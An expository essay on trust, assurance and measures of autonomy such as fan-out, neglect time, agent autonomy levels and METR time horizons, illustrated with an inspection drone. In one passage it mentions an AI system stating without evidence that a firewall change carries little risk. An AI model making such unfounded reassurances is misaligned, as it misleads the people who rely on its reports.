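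The condition about correct use makes trustworthiness depend on what people believe. Trustworthiness usually means how far a system deserves to be relied on, whatever anyone thinks of it. In Tate's version, a drone is less trustworthy if its supervisors wrongly think it can fly in a gale, because they will send it out in one. Oddly, training the supervisors can then make the drone more trustworthy without any change to the drone itself. An assurance case therefore has to include evidence about the supervisors as well.

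Tate considers a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Whether it is assured therefore depends on who must decide, how much confidence they require and how much the evidence justifies. An authority that accepted the 95 per cent level would be satisfied with 3,000 clean flights, if it had no doubts about the receiver, while one that required 99 per cent would want about 4,600.

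A system can also be trustworthy without being assured. Tate compares autonomous systems to early bridges, which were often easier to build than to rate for weight. A bridge might have been strong enough for a loaded wagon before anyone could show it. He argues that until testing improves, authorities must either field systems of unknown trustworthiness or limit themselves to uses for which they have good evidence.

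### Different arguments for different people

In 2020, Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz wrote that the Pentagon's testing should build trust with the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to delegate a task to it. Tate replies that the commander and the operator need different things.

A commander decides whether to deploy the system, and so needs assurance in Tate's sense. For the drone, the figure of one stray in 1,000 flights would help the commander because it describes many flights together. It is little help to the operator, who has to decide whether to leave this drone flying in this gust. The aim for operators is appropriate reliance, which depends on training, familiarity and the design of the controls as well as on test results.

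A regulator wants to know that the system complies with laws, regulations and standards, and may tolerate less risk of injury than a manufacturer or insurer would. Members of the public can suffer if the system fails, even if they never buy or operate it. They also tend to know less about the technology, so a table of test results that satisfies the regulator may not persuade them. Tate expects the psychology of trust to matter as much as actual trustworthiness when developers address customers and the public.

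Tate's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had grounded after two fatal crashes. When American Airlines returned the aircraft to service, it publicised that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate notes that this was irrelevant to regulators but might well have affected how trustworthy the public thought the redesigned aircraft was.

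The regulators had good reason to ignore the passenger list. Even a dangerous airliner completes nearly all of its flights, so one safe landing is almost no evidence about a redesign, whoever is on board. The public had slightly more reason to take notice, because the list was some evidence that people close to the airline believed in the aircraft, though it could not show that they were right. The manufacturer also cannot control how an audience reacts, which is part of Tate's argument that engineers cannot build trust into a machine.

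### Assurance from incentives

The airline's president had a great deal to lose from another crash, so a passenger might have concluded that the president would not board, or let anyone else board, without making sure the aircraft was safe. The passenger could have reached this conclusion from the president's interests, without any opinion of his honesty.

*Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) uses "assurance" for the expectation that someone will cooperate because incentives lead them to. Trust, by contrast, is a bias that leads people to think better of someone than their incomplete information warrants. A questionnaire based on this work, described in UBC Sauder's *Trust in People*, defines trust as the "expectation of goodwill and benign intent".

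Assurance can make trust less necessary. Suppose a contractor who maintains the drone could save £10,000 by skipping a set of checks. The owner's audits would catch this one time in four, and the penalty is £60,000, so skipping the checks would cost the contractor an average of £15,000 in penalties. The owner can therefore expect even a contractor who cares only about money to carry out the checks. If the owner cuts back on audits and the chance of detection falls to one in ten, the average penalty drops to £6,000. The contractor would then gain by skipping the checks, so the owner has to trust the contractor to do them.

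The camera that watches an employee in McKnight and Chervany's example provides assurance in this sense, as does the prospect of lost business that keeps diamond dealers honest.

Long relationships can also provide assurance, since each side would lose by ending them. Yamagishi and Yamagishi point out that staying in them means giving up better offers elsewhere. An owner who stays with a familiar contractor at £100,000 a year, when an unknown one offers the same work for £80,000, pays £20,000 a year for certainty. As the difference grows, people who are more willing to think well of strangers should find it easier to leave. On this theory, trust is most useful to people who are leaving the relationships that gave them assurance.

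Yamagishi and Yamagishi assumed that networks of committed relationships play a larger part in Japanese than in American society, and surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. The Americans trusted people in general more and considered reputation more important, while the Japanese considered it more useful to deal with others through personal relations. These results supported most of the predictions. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so the survey cannot show that committed relationships caused the difference in trust.

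Experiments give somewhat stronger support. In *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe found in two experiments that uncertainty about others led people to form committed relationships with particular partners, and that people with high general trust did so less often. The World Economic Forum's *This is how trust changes across cultures* (2018) describes research in which Japanese participants were more willing than British ones to make costly commitments when these reduced their financial risk. This fits the theory, since the participants were in effect paying for assurance.

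Penalties can't deter a drone, so assurance of this kind has to concern the people responsible for it. The drone's supervisor may be more willing to leave it flying if the manufacturer pays for every crash. But she should check what behavior the payments encourage, because a manufacturer that pays for crashes but not for missed leaks has a reason to make a drone that turns back too early.

### When to trust and when to assure

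Flechais, Riegelsberger and Sasse (2005), in *Divide and Conquer*, applied the social scientists' distinction between trust and assurance to computer security. A secure system has to work when people use it as intended, and people have to use it that way. They argue that much of what security specialists call trust would count as assurance in social science. Designers who distinguish the two can choose between them, and well-placed trust can benefit an organisation's culture and performance.

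In a control room where supervisors must not share passwords, the manager could record every login, audit the records and punish offenders, or could explain the danger and rely on the staff. Auditing gives more protection against a dishonest supervisor, but it costs money and may annoy honest ones, who might then do no more than the rules require. It would make sense to audit access to the software that keeps the drone away from the airport and to rely on the staff where a lapse would do little harm.

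Singer and Bishop (2020), in *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful*, are more suspicious of trust. They argue that vulnerabilities stem from trust relationships, which a risk analysis should identify and minimise. Their approach is also useful for examining assurance. If the manager introduces audits, the control room depends less on the honesty of 20 supervisors but begins to depend on the auditor and the login software. The number of people who could do harm unnoticed may fall a long way, but not to zero, so the manager still has to decide whom to trust.

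Hard assurance can shift dependence in the same way. The Common Criteria are an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) explains that such schemes give buyers structured third-party evidence in place of an understanding that no buyer of a complex product could reach alone. The buyer no longer has to take the vendor's word but must depend on the evaluator. If the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator, the buyer has reason to ask about the evaluator's incentives as well as its methods.

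### The meanings compared

| | Soft assurance | Hard assurance | Assurance from incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A property or behaviour of the system that can change a user's trust | Grounds for justified confidence in a claim about the system | An expectation that people will behave well because it pays them to |
| Example | The drone displays the gust speed and its own limit | Radar records and an argument about the airport's airspace | The manufacturer pays for every crash |
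| Who mainly uses it | The supervisor | The authority that approves the flights | Anyone who would lose if the manufacturer were careless |
| Relation to trust | Raises or lowers it | Can justify it, but may leave it unchanged | Makes it less necessary |
| How it can mislead | The message is false, or the supervisor misreads it | A premise is false, or the conclusion does not follow | The incentives reward the wrong thing |

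A single warranty can act as an incentive, a reassurance and evidence. If it covers crashes in winds up to 12 metres per second, it gives the manufacturer a reason to make the drone robust. Reading it may make a supervisor more willing to send the drone out. It is also weak evidence about the drone, since a manufacturer that expected many crashes would probably not have offered it. But a reviewer could not rely on it heavily, because the manufacturer may simply have misjudged the risk or included the expense of crashes in the price.

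### Strong evidence and unwilling supervisors

The airport's regulator might accept the drone's assurance case, including the radar records, while the supervisors still refuse to fly it in anything above a light breeze. Suppose the owner plans 200 inspections a month, 60 of them in winds of 8 to 12 metres per second. The drone wobbles in these winds, and supervisors recall it on 45 of the 60 flights. Even if every other flight succeeds, the drone completes only 155 inspections, or 77.5 per cent of those planned.

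The claim about the airspace is unaffected, and the regulator has no reason to withdraw its approval. But the drone fails Tate's condition about correct use, since its supervisors do not use it as its designers intended. Brat and colleagues report that participants in the NASA workshop identified such problems between people and machines as the largest barrier to certification standards for increasingly autonomous systems. Further test flights would strengthen the case about the airspace but would give the supervisors no new reason to ignore the wobble.

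The owner should first find out whether the supervisors are right. They may have noticed a loose motor mount that the tests missed, in which case their refusal is evidence against the drone. If engineers find that the wobble is harmless, the owner can tell the supervisors why, show them recordings of flights with the same wobble and let them practise in stronger winds. These measures are soft assurance and training, and they draw on the hard assurance the owner already has.

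The supervisors' willingness to rely on the system may not last. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard see a tension between sociological accounts of trust, which treat it as uncertain and changing, and formal verification, which needs a stable specification. A single crash at another site could make the supervisors unwilling again, even if the assurance case stayed the same.

### Reassurance without evidence

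A manufacturer could also fit the drone with a green light labelled "safe to continue" without testing the drone in strong wind. If supervisors relied on the light, it would be a soft assurance with no hard assurance to support it, and nobody, including the manufacturer, would know whether relying on it was a mistake.

Trust seals, the badges on online shops that suggest someone has checked the website, are a real parallel. Sasse, in *Making systems secure and usable*, reports that people did not reliably notice the seals. Those who did became more inclined to trust the site, without verifying the seals or understanding what they meant. Some assumed that a payment company such as Visa had checked the site. Sasse concludes that the seals make most users more vulnerable. Dykstra, like Lumbroso, sees a similar danger in plausible explanations, for example when an AI system states without evidence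 that a firewall change carries little risk.

A run of good luck can lead supervisors to trust a system more than they should. A drone that crashed on one flight in ten would have about a 12 per cent chance of completing its first 20 flights without crashing. Supervisors who had seen those flights might well take them as proof that the light worked. They might also assume that the manufacturer would never risk a false light, although the contract may leave the owner to pay for crashes.

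The manufacturer should keep the light off until it has tested the drone, and then use the assurance case to decide when the light may come on. If the claim covers winds below 12 metres per second, the light should go out at 12, or at a lower reading if the wind sensor tends to read low. It should also go out when the drone loses its satellite signal, if no test covered that condition. The supervisor would then see the limits of the evidence on her screen without reading the case.

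## Autonomy as reduced human intervention over extended periods

University of Colorado Boulder's *What is an Autonomous System?* defines autonomy as the ability to do complex tasks with "substantially reduced human intervention for increasingly extended periods", in some cases from far away. Autonomy in this sense depends on how much human help a machine gets and how long it keeps working with little of it. A supervisor who spends her whole shift answering one drone's questions cannot look after a second drone, however good the first one's assurance case is. The definition does not require a machine to do without people altogether, since the source adds that an autonomous system always interacts with humans.

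Robotics has a similar but stricter definition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) reports that roboticists broadly take autonomy to mean working "without a human operator" for a protracted period, citing George Bekey's 2005 textbook among other sources. A drone that needs one correction an hour does not meet this definition if the protracted period is a day, but it may meet the Colorado definition.

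### Intervention and duration

The definition has two variables, the number of interventions and the length of operation, and measuring autonomy requires both. A drone that flies for three minutes and one that flies for three hours may both need no intervention. Two other drones may each fly for three hours, one with two corrections and the other with 90. Engineers can combine the variables by reporting the average flying time per intervention, which is 90 minutes for the drone with two corrections and two minutes for the drone with 90. This average treats all interventions as equal, but approving a plan may take two seconds while steering a drone out of a narrow valley may take ten minutes, so the supervisor's total time matters too.

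"Reduced" also needs a point of comparison. A drone that needs help every 10 minutes has far more autonomy than one flown by joystick, but less than last year's model if that needed help every 20 minutes.

The short definition leaves out the task, the environment and how well the machine has to perform. A leak-detection drone might fly for 40 minutes without help over open fields in still air, but not in a gusty valley. It might manage 40 minutes only if its owner accepts that it will miss one leak in five.

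### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the time a person can ignore it before its performance becomes unacceptable. They describe a simple robot that accepts a compass direction and a distance, and stops when it has covered the distance or met a rock or tree. Its effectiveness is the speed at which it approaches its target. Average effectiveness over many journeys falls the longer the user ignores the robot, because the robot has stopped in more of them. Neglect time ends when effectiveness drops below a minimum chosen by the experimenter.

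The minimum effectiveness chosen can greatly change the neglect time. If average effectiveness starts at 1 metre per second and falls by 0.02 every minute, a minimum of 0.8 gives a neglect time of 10 minutes, and a minimum of 0.5 gives 25 minutes.

Olsen and Goodrich compare neglect time (*NT*) with interaction effort (*IE*), roughly the time the user spends dealing with the robot, including working out what it should do next. The share of the user's time that the robot demands is:

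Attention demand = *IE* / (*IE* + *NT*)

Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once, is the inverse:

Fan-out = (*IE* + *NT*) / *IE*

If a drone can fly unattended for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, its attention demand is 3/30, or 10 per cent, and its fan-out is 10. The supervisor could give ten drones three minutes each and return to the first just as it needed her. She would have no time for anything else, and if one drone needed more than three minutes, she would be late to all the others.

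Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, allow for what the robot does during the interaction. They divide activity time (*AT*), the time for which a robot makes effective progress after a command, by interaction time (*IT*):

Fan-out = *AT* / *IT*, where *AT* = *O* × *IT* + *NT*

Here *O* is the share of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. If the drone keeps inspecting while the supervisor deals with it, *O* is 1, activity time is 30 minutes and fan-out is still 10. If it hovers until she finishes, *O* is 0, activity time is 27 minutes and fan-out is 9. She can still look after ten drones then, but one of them is always hovering.

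Fan-out doesn't measure how long a system can work without intervention. A drone that works for 27 seconds and then needs three seconds of attention also has a fan-out of 10, but its supervisor is free for only 27 seconds at a time. Since the Colorado definition requires extended periods, an engineer who uses it should report neglect time as well as fan-out.

Fan-out can also change without any change to the drone. Doubling the neglect time to 54 minutes would raise fan-out from 10 to 19, but so would a better control screen that halved the interaction time to 90 seconds. A more autonomous machine can also have a lower fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but takes its orders in formal logic, which is very hard to write. If the drone's neglect time doubled to 54 minutes but each interaction took nine minutes, fan-out would drop to 7.

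### The same robots in different mazes

Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Eight people at a time competed for cash prizes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle. Bouncing robots bounced off and tried to get closer to the goal, and planning robots could see nearby obstacles and work out a way round them. The average fan-outs were:

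| Robot | Obstacles in 35% of the maze | Obstacles in 22% of the maze | 35%, on a smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The planning robots had the same software in all three conditions. With fewer obstacles, their activity time rose by about two thirds and their fan-out by more than three quarters. If a manufacturer quoted only the figure from the easier maze, it would be accurate but would mislead a buyer with a cluttered warehouse. The smaller display, which forced people to scroll, cut the planning robots' fan-out by about a fifth. The published figures imply that their activity time hardly changed, so the loss came from the interface.

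In another competition, Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. Slow robots take longer to reach an obstacle, so a user can ignore them for longer. The slowest bouncing robots had a fan-out of 4.44, while the fastest, which moved five times as quickly, had a fan-out of 1.62. Multiplying fan-out by speed gives a rough estimate of the ground the active robots covered, which was about 80 per cent greater for the fastest robots. An owner who wanted only long periods without intervention would have chosen the slowest robots and got the least searching done. However, Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowness might help if the robot's task were to study the rocks and trees along the way.

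### When the supervisor steps in early

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They put a robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Video recordings showed that users redirected robots heading for dead ends, and often gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them to get past obstacles. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, measured from one command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command.

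That measure fits real use better, but it partly measures the user. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate how long a robot can manage by itself from how long a person estimates it can. In their model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below this limit the more the person's estimate differs from the robot's ability. They found that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out.

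If the supervisor believes each drone can work alone for only 12 minutes, when it can really work alone for 27, she will return to it after 12 minutes and can look after only (3 + 12)/3 = 5 drones instead of 10. Overestimating would not help her. If she believed each drone could work alone for 60 minutes, she could take on 21, but each would work for at most 30 minutes in every 63, so on average no more than 10 would be working.

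*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to point the other way. It finds that the largest team one person can manage is always at least as large as the usual fan-out estimate, and that variation in interaction and neglect times affects the size of that team. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, because a robot can belong to a team while it waits for attention, and a simulated operator may not share a real operator's doubts about the robots.

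### Self-government and delegation

In philosophy, autonomy is self-government. Immanuel Kant called a will autonomous when it acts on a law it gives itself. A pipeline drone is not autonomous in this sense even if it flies for a year without help, because its owner chose its purpose. Few engineers would want a drone to choose its own purpose. Olsen and Goodrich, for example, say they want effective servants that do "what we want when we want it".

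SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, advises against calling vehicles autonomous, partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and their users' commands. It also says the word obscures whether a vehicle relies on outside help, for instance to collect data. The Colorado definition doesn't address this reliance either. A drone that gets its route from a computer on the ground may need no human intervention, but it still depends on a working radio link.

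Israelsen and Ahmed adopt Christopher Miller's view of autonomy as delegation. On this view, the user is a supervisor who mainly needs to know whether the machine can do the delegated task within her "intent frame", which includes her goals and limits. They use this to resolve the apparent contradiction of building autonomous machines to relieve people of complex reasoning and then making users study how the machines reason. Delegation can also be brief. A drone that chooses its own route on a four-minute flight has autonomy in Miller's sense, even though it does not operate for an extended period.

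The University of York defines autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control. The definition deliberately allows outside influence, since a self-driving car should respond to other cars and to pedestrians. This capability can matter for only a fraction of a second, as when a car's emergency brake decides whether the shape ahead is a person or a lamp-post. The Colorado definition fits such a brake poorly, because a driver may drive all day and need the brake to make only one decision.

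### All or nothing?

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, stated in 2012 that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level. By contrast, Newman (2020), writing about aviation in *Coming to Terms*, calls "supervised autonomy" an oxymoron. He argues that a machine performs a task either autonomously or under supervision, with nothing in between.

Newman's distinction depends on whether a person is supervising the machine. Supervising means watching it while able and willing to intervene, even if the person never does. The machine is autonomous if the person is only observing, with no ability to intervene, or if they could intervene but are not watching. The developer therefore creates automation, but the user decides whether to grant autonomy and may decide differently on another day.

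Under Newman's definition, a system is either autonomous or not at any given moment, but its autonomy can still be measured by degree over a whole flight. If a supervisor watches a drone for 30 seconds in every ten minutes, the drone is autonomous in Newman's sense for the other nine and a half, or 95 per cent of the flight. Newman also accepts that a mission can mix supervised and unsupervised tasks. In King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, autonomy is itself a matter of degree, and the preferred term is "systems with autonomous capabilities".

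A more serious drawback of Newman's account for designers is that it makes trust part of autonomy. He holds that users leave a machine unsupervised because they trust it and accept liability for it. But the overworked supervisor with ten drones may ignore one that she distrusts. That drone counts as autonomous under Newman's rule about watching but not under his condition about trust. The Colorado vocabulary handles this case better because designers can use it to describe the drone as highly autonomous but little trusted by its supervisor. It also lets engineers investigate whether more trust leads to fewer interventions, a link that Newman partly builds into his definition.

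### Numbered levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation in 1978. At the lowest level, the person does everything, and at the highest, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. In a widely used later version, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. If a drone proposes 20 detours and its supervisor agrees with all of them, she intervenes 20 times at level five, by approving each detour, and not at all at level six. She has to read every proposal at both levels, so counting interventions would greatly exaggerate the difference in her workload.

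IEEE says levels of autonomy are useful in design because they specify what the operator must supply and what checks a system must pass before the operator can safely do less. The Defense Science Board recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating levels. It thought people wrongly took them to mean that a vehicle stays at one level throughout, when different functions may need different amounts of human control at different times.

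NIST's framework for unmanned systems rates human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity separately. The Colorado definition mostly covers human independence. A drone that follows a straight pipe across a field and one that follows a branching pipe through a town may need equally few interventions, but the second would rate higher on mission and environmental complexity under the NIST framework. The framework therefore adds two conditions that the Colorado definition lacks, though an engineer would still have to add a standard of performance.

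The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy" but does not number the levels. The recitals explain the phrase as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. This wording is close to Colorado's but omits duration. The omission suits the definition's purpose of determining which systems the Act covers, because a system that runs for two seconds may affect someone's loan as much as one that runs for a week.

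### Levels for AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, have prompted new autonomy scales. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, and the agent has the same model and tools at every level. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent helps when asked. At level 3, the agent does most of the work but consults the user about its plan and references. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, and while it works the user can only read the logs or switch it off.

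Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose five levels for deciding what agents may do inside a company. They work at ExxonMobil, where an agent's mistakes could be physical. Although both scales run from 1 to 5, the numbers do not match:

| Level | User's role, in the scale by Feng's group | What the agent may do, in the ExxonMobil scale |
|---|---|---|
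| 1 | Operator, who directs the work | Carry out a bounded task when someone calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the work | Advise, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives feedback and direction | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or another safeguard |
| 4 | Approver, who removes obstacles and signs off important actions | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each action |
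| 5 | Observer, who can only watch or shut the agent down | Make decisions within policies that people have set in advance |

A level 2 agent can work on its own share of a task under the first scale but can only give advice under the second. At level 4, the user approves consequential actions under the first scale, while the second lets the agent take them without asking. If a contract required "level 4 autonomy" without naming the scale, the two parties could disagree about whether the agent needs approval for such actions.

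Some scales also mix autonomy with versatility. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a taxonomy by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in which a system with restricted autonomy can do one automated task, a system with partial autonomy can do a range of tasks, and a system with full autonomy can do everything without oversight. A drone that learned to photograph roofs as well as pipelines would apparently move up a level, even if it needed as much help as before.

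### Hard cases

A thermostat can run a house's heating for years while people touch it only to change the temperature. If autonomy depended only on interventions and time, it would be more autonomous than any drone. The University of York would probably class it as automatic, as it does a kettle that switches itself off, because it reserves "autonomous" mainly for machines that face open surroundings, a very large range of options and considerable uncertainty. Newman thinks that any such threshold of complexity is arbitrary and that even a lift can be autonomous. Colorado's fuller wording refers to "complex tasks", which seems to exclude the thermostat, but it does not specify where complexity begins. Designers can mostly ignore this question because they need to compare drones with one another on the same task.

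A low intervention rate is harder to interpret when nobody can interrupt the machine. Newman's example is a vehicle on Mars, which people cannot control closely because of the communication delay. The vehicle has to handle each rock by itself, so its low intervention rate is some evidence of skill. But an engineer could achieve the same rate on a pipeline drone by removing the stop button. The drone would fly no better, and its supervisor could no longer correct it. A fair measure has to record the interventions that the supervisor needed to make but could not, as well as those she made.

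Other machines do well because they ask for help often. Suppose two delivery robots have the same daily round. One asks its supervisor 12 questions, which take her 20 seconds each to answer, and completes every delivery. The other asks nothing, but gets stuck once a day and takes her 40 minutes to free. The second robot is more autonomous by number of interventions, one against 12, but much less autonomous by the supervisor's time, 40 minutes against four. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) treats a request for help as a possible sign of greater autonomy. On its scale, an agent at level 3 can decide when to transfer control back to a human, which agents at lower levels cannot. The designer of the first robot could cut its interventions to almost nothing by disabling the questions, but the robot would soon get stuck too, and the supervisor would have to free it.

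Finally, a record of interventions misses failures that nobody notices. If a drone spends three hours inspecting the wrong pipeline, the record shows three hours of perfect autonomy. The drone's neglect time should come out close to zero, but only if the measure of effectiveness can detect the mistake. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot may approach its target quickly while entering a dead end that it will have to back out of. The drone's speed along the pipe would be just as misleading, so someone has to check the finished inspection before crediting the drone with three hours of autonomy.

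### What a machine can do and what it may do

Zheng and colleagues distinguish what an agent can technically do from what an organisation authorises it to do. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need approval. In their procedure, reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which limits how much autonomy they can allow. They then consider the risks and whether people can reverse the agent's actions. Changes that a coding agent saves to a version-control system are fairly easy to reverse, for example, but commands that an agent sends to a chemical plant are not. The reviewers then choose a level of autonomy at which the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues applied the procedure to a data engineering agent already in use, and held it at a level of autonomy below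 its assessed capability.

Capability and permission can both differ from what happens in practice. Suppose a drone can fly for 27 minutes without help, a regulator requires its supervisor to approve further flight at least every 15 minutes, and she is nervous and redirects it every five. Doubling the 27 minutes would improve the drone, but she would still intervene every five. Colorado's fuller wording calls autonomy an ability, which fits the 27-minute figure, while the shorter definition, "operation with reduced human intervention", fits the five-minute one. An engineer who writes a requirement for more autonomy should specify which figure has to rise.

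*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) cites Bradshaw and colleagues for the view that an autonomous system needs at least self-sufficiency and self-direction. The drone is self-sufficient for the 27 minutes that it can look after itself, but its self-direction depends on how much freedom the regulator and the supervisor give it.

It is less clear whether low capability should always mean low permission. Zheng and colleagues allow an agent at their lowest level of capability to act only when someone calls it. Feng and colleagues argue that a less capable agent can work autonomously if its task is simple and well defined. The thermostat supports their argument. For a supervised machine, it is more useful to ask whether it is capable enough for a particular task in a particular place. The answer again depends on the conditions that the short definition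 omits.

*Defining AI Agents* reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent performs. Feng and colleagues propose "assisted evaluations" instead. Testers first run an agent alone, then add approvals, consultation and closer collaboration until it reaches a chosen success rate, and classify it by the least help it needed. This method accounts for acceptable performance, but it can conflict with their own definition of autonomy as a design choice. An agent that could finish alone but was designed to wait for approval would stall in the first round. If the testers removed the wait, the agent would pass at level 5, but the result would describe a version that nobody had deployed.

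### Long tasks and long runs

The 50 per cent time horizon, a well-known measure in AI research, is given in hours and is easy to mistake for neglect time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the AI's chance of success as the human time increases. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

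METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases an agent's time horizon on how long tasks take people, and states that it is not the length of time the agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. Records of how long coding agents run unattended are a separate measure. METR also does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because separate people could solve them in parallel. Similarly, a drone that spent 1,000 hours checking identical valves would only have repeated a short task.

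By definition, an agent with a two-hour horizon is about as likely to fail as to succeed on tasks of that length, so the horizon does not show that a supervisor can safely ignore the agent for two hours, or even for 20 minutes. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more, especially when mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to detect. The horizon also varies greatly with the type of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual work on a computer than for software tasks, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

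The figures are uncertain even for software. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Equal multiples of the horizon also do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that took people two minutes and those that took 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

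*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports rapid progress and growing difficulty in measuring it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. An agent could have worked on such a design for hours without intervention, so no one could have detected the problem from a log of its run time.

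A longer horizon may not save the supervisor time. METR cautions that an AI system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human work. If an agent needs ten three-minute interventions on a task and its successor needs five eight-minute ones, the supervisor's work rises from 30 minutes to 40. The successor is twice as autonomous if autonomy is measured by the number of interventions, but less autonomous if it is measured by the supervisor's time.

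## Measuring trust, assurance and autonomy separately

Suppose a supervisor intervened 12 times in her drone's inspections last month and six times this month. The drone may have become more capable, or she may have become more willing to depend on it, perhaps because a new display gives her better information. She may also have stopped paying attention. Her employer would welcome some of these changes and worry about others, but can't tell from the number of interventions alone which of them occurred.

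An engineer can rule out some explanations by reviewing recordings of the flights and deciding when the drone needed help. Say that it needed help six times last month, and that she gave it every time but also intervened six times unnecessarily. The total could have fallen to six in at least three ways:

| | Times the drone needed help | Times she failed to give it | Unnecessary interventions | Total interventions |
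|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| The drone is more capable | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| She is more willing to depend on it | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| She is less attentive | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With these extra counts, the engineer can tell a better drone from a careless supervisor. But a supervisor who trusts the drone too much may fail to act on as many problems as an inattentive one, so the engineer also has to find out whether she noticed the problems and left them to the drone. The counts also don't isolate the new display's effect, because a display that works as a soft assurance reduces interventions by changing her trust. To measure that effect, the engineer could give the display to half the supervisors, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest.

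### Asking people

Trust is a state of mind, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists the items of two questionnaires about automated decision aids. One contains 12 statements, including "I am wary of the automated decision aid", "The automated decision aid has integrity" and "I am familiar with the automated decision aid". The other mostly concerns the aid's performance, such as how well people can predict its behaviour from moment to moment.

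None of these items directly measures people's willingness to depend on the aid although it may fail. Most measure trusting beliefs, and the familiarity item measures neither. A supervisor who has struggled with a bad drone for a year will be very familiar with it. If her familiarity rating rises from 1 to 7 while her other 11 ratings stay the same, her average score rises by half a point, though she may be no more willing to depend on the drone than before.

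Five of the 12 statements are negative, and researchers usually reverse their scores before combining them with the rest. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) object that many trust researchers now regard trust and distrust as separate attitudes that a person can hold at the same time. For example, a supervisor may trust her drone's navigation but strongly distrust its battery. The combined score would put her in the middle, with someone who has no strong opinion about either.

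Vereschak and her co-authors surveyed 83 papers that report experiments on trust in AI systems that help people make decisions. Only 22 of the papers define trust, and they use 11 different definitions. The 32 papers with multi-item questionnaires use 21 different ones. In 19 of these papers, the researchers altered the original questionnaire, for example by dropping items. Vereschak's team found no case in which anyone had validated the altered version.

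In 12 of the studies, participants had nothing at stake. Vereschak and colleagues argue that such experiments measure confidence, because trust requires vulnerability. The same objection applies under the Colorado definition, since willingness to depend on a machine means little if its failure would have no consequences. Simulating danger may not solve the problem. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility 1.5 out of 7.

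Some researchers have looked for signs of trust that people cannot control, such as heart rate and skin conductance. The studies in the survey that used these two measures found no relationship with trust.

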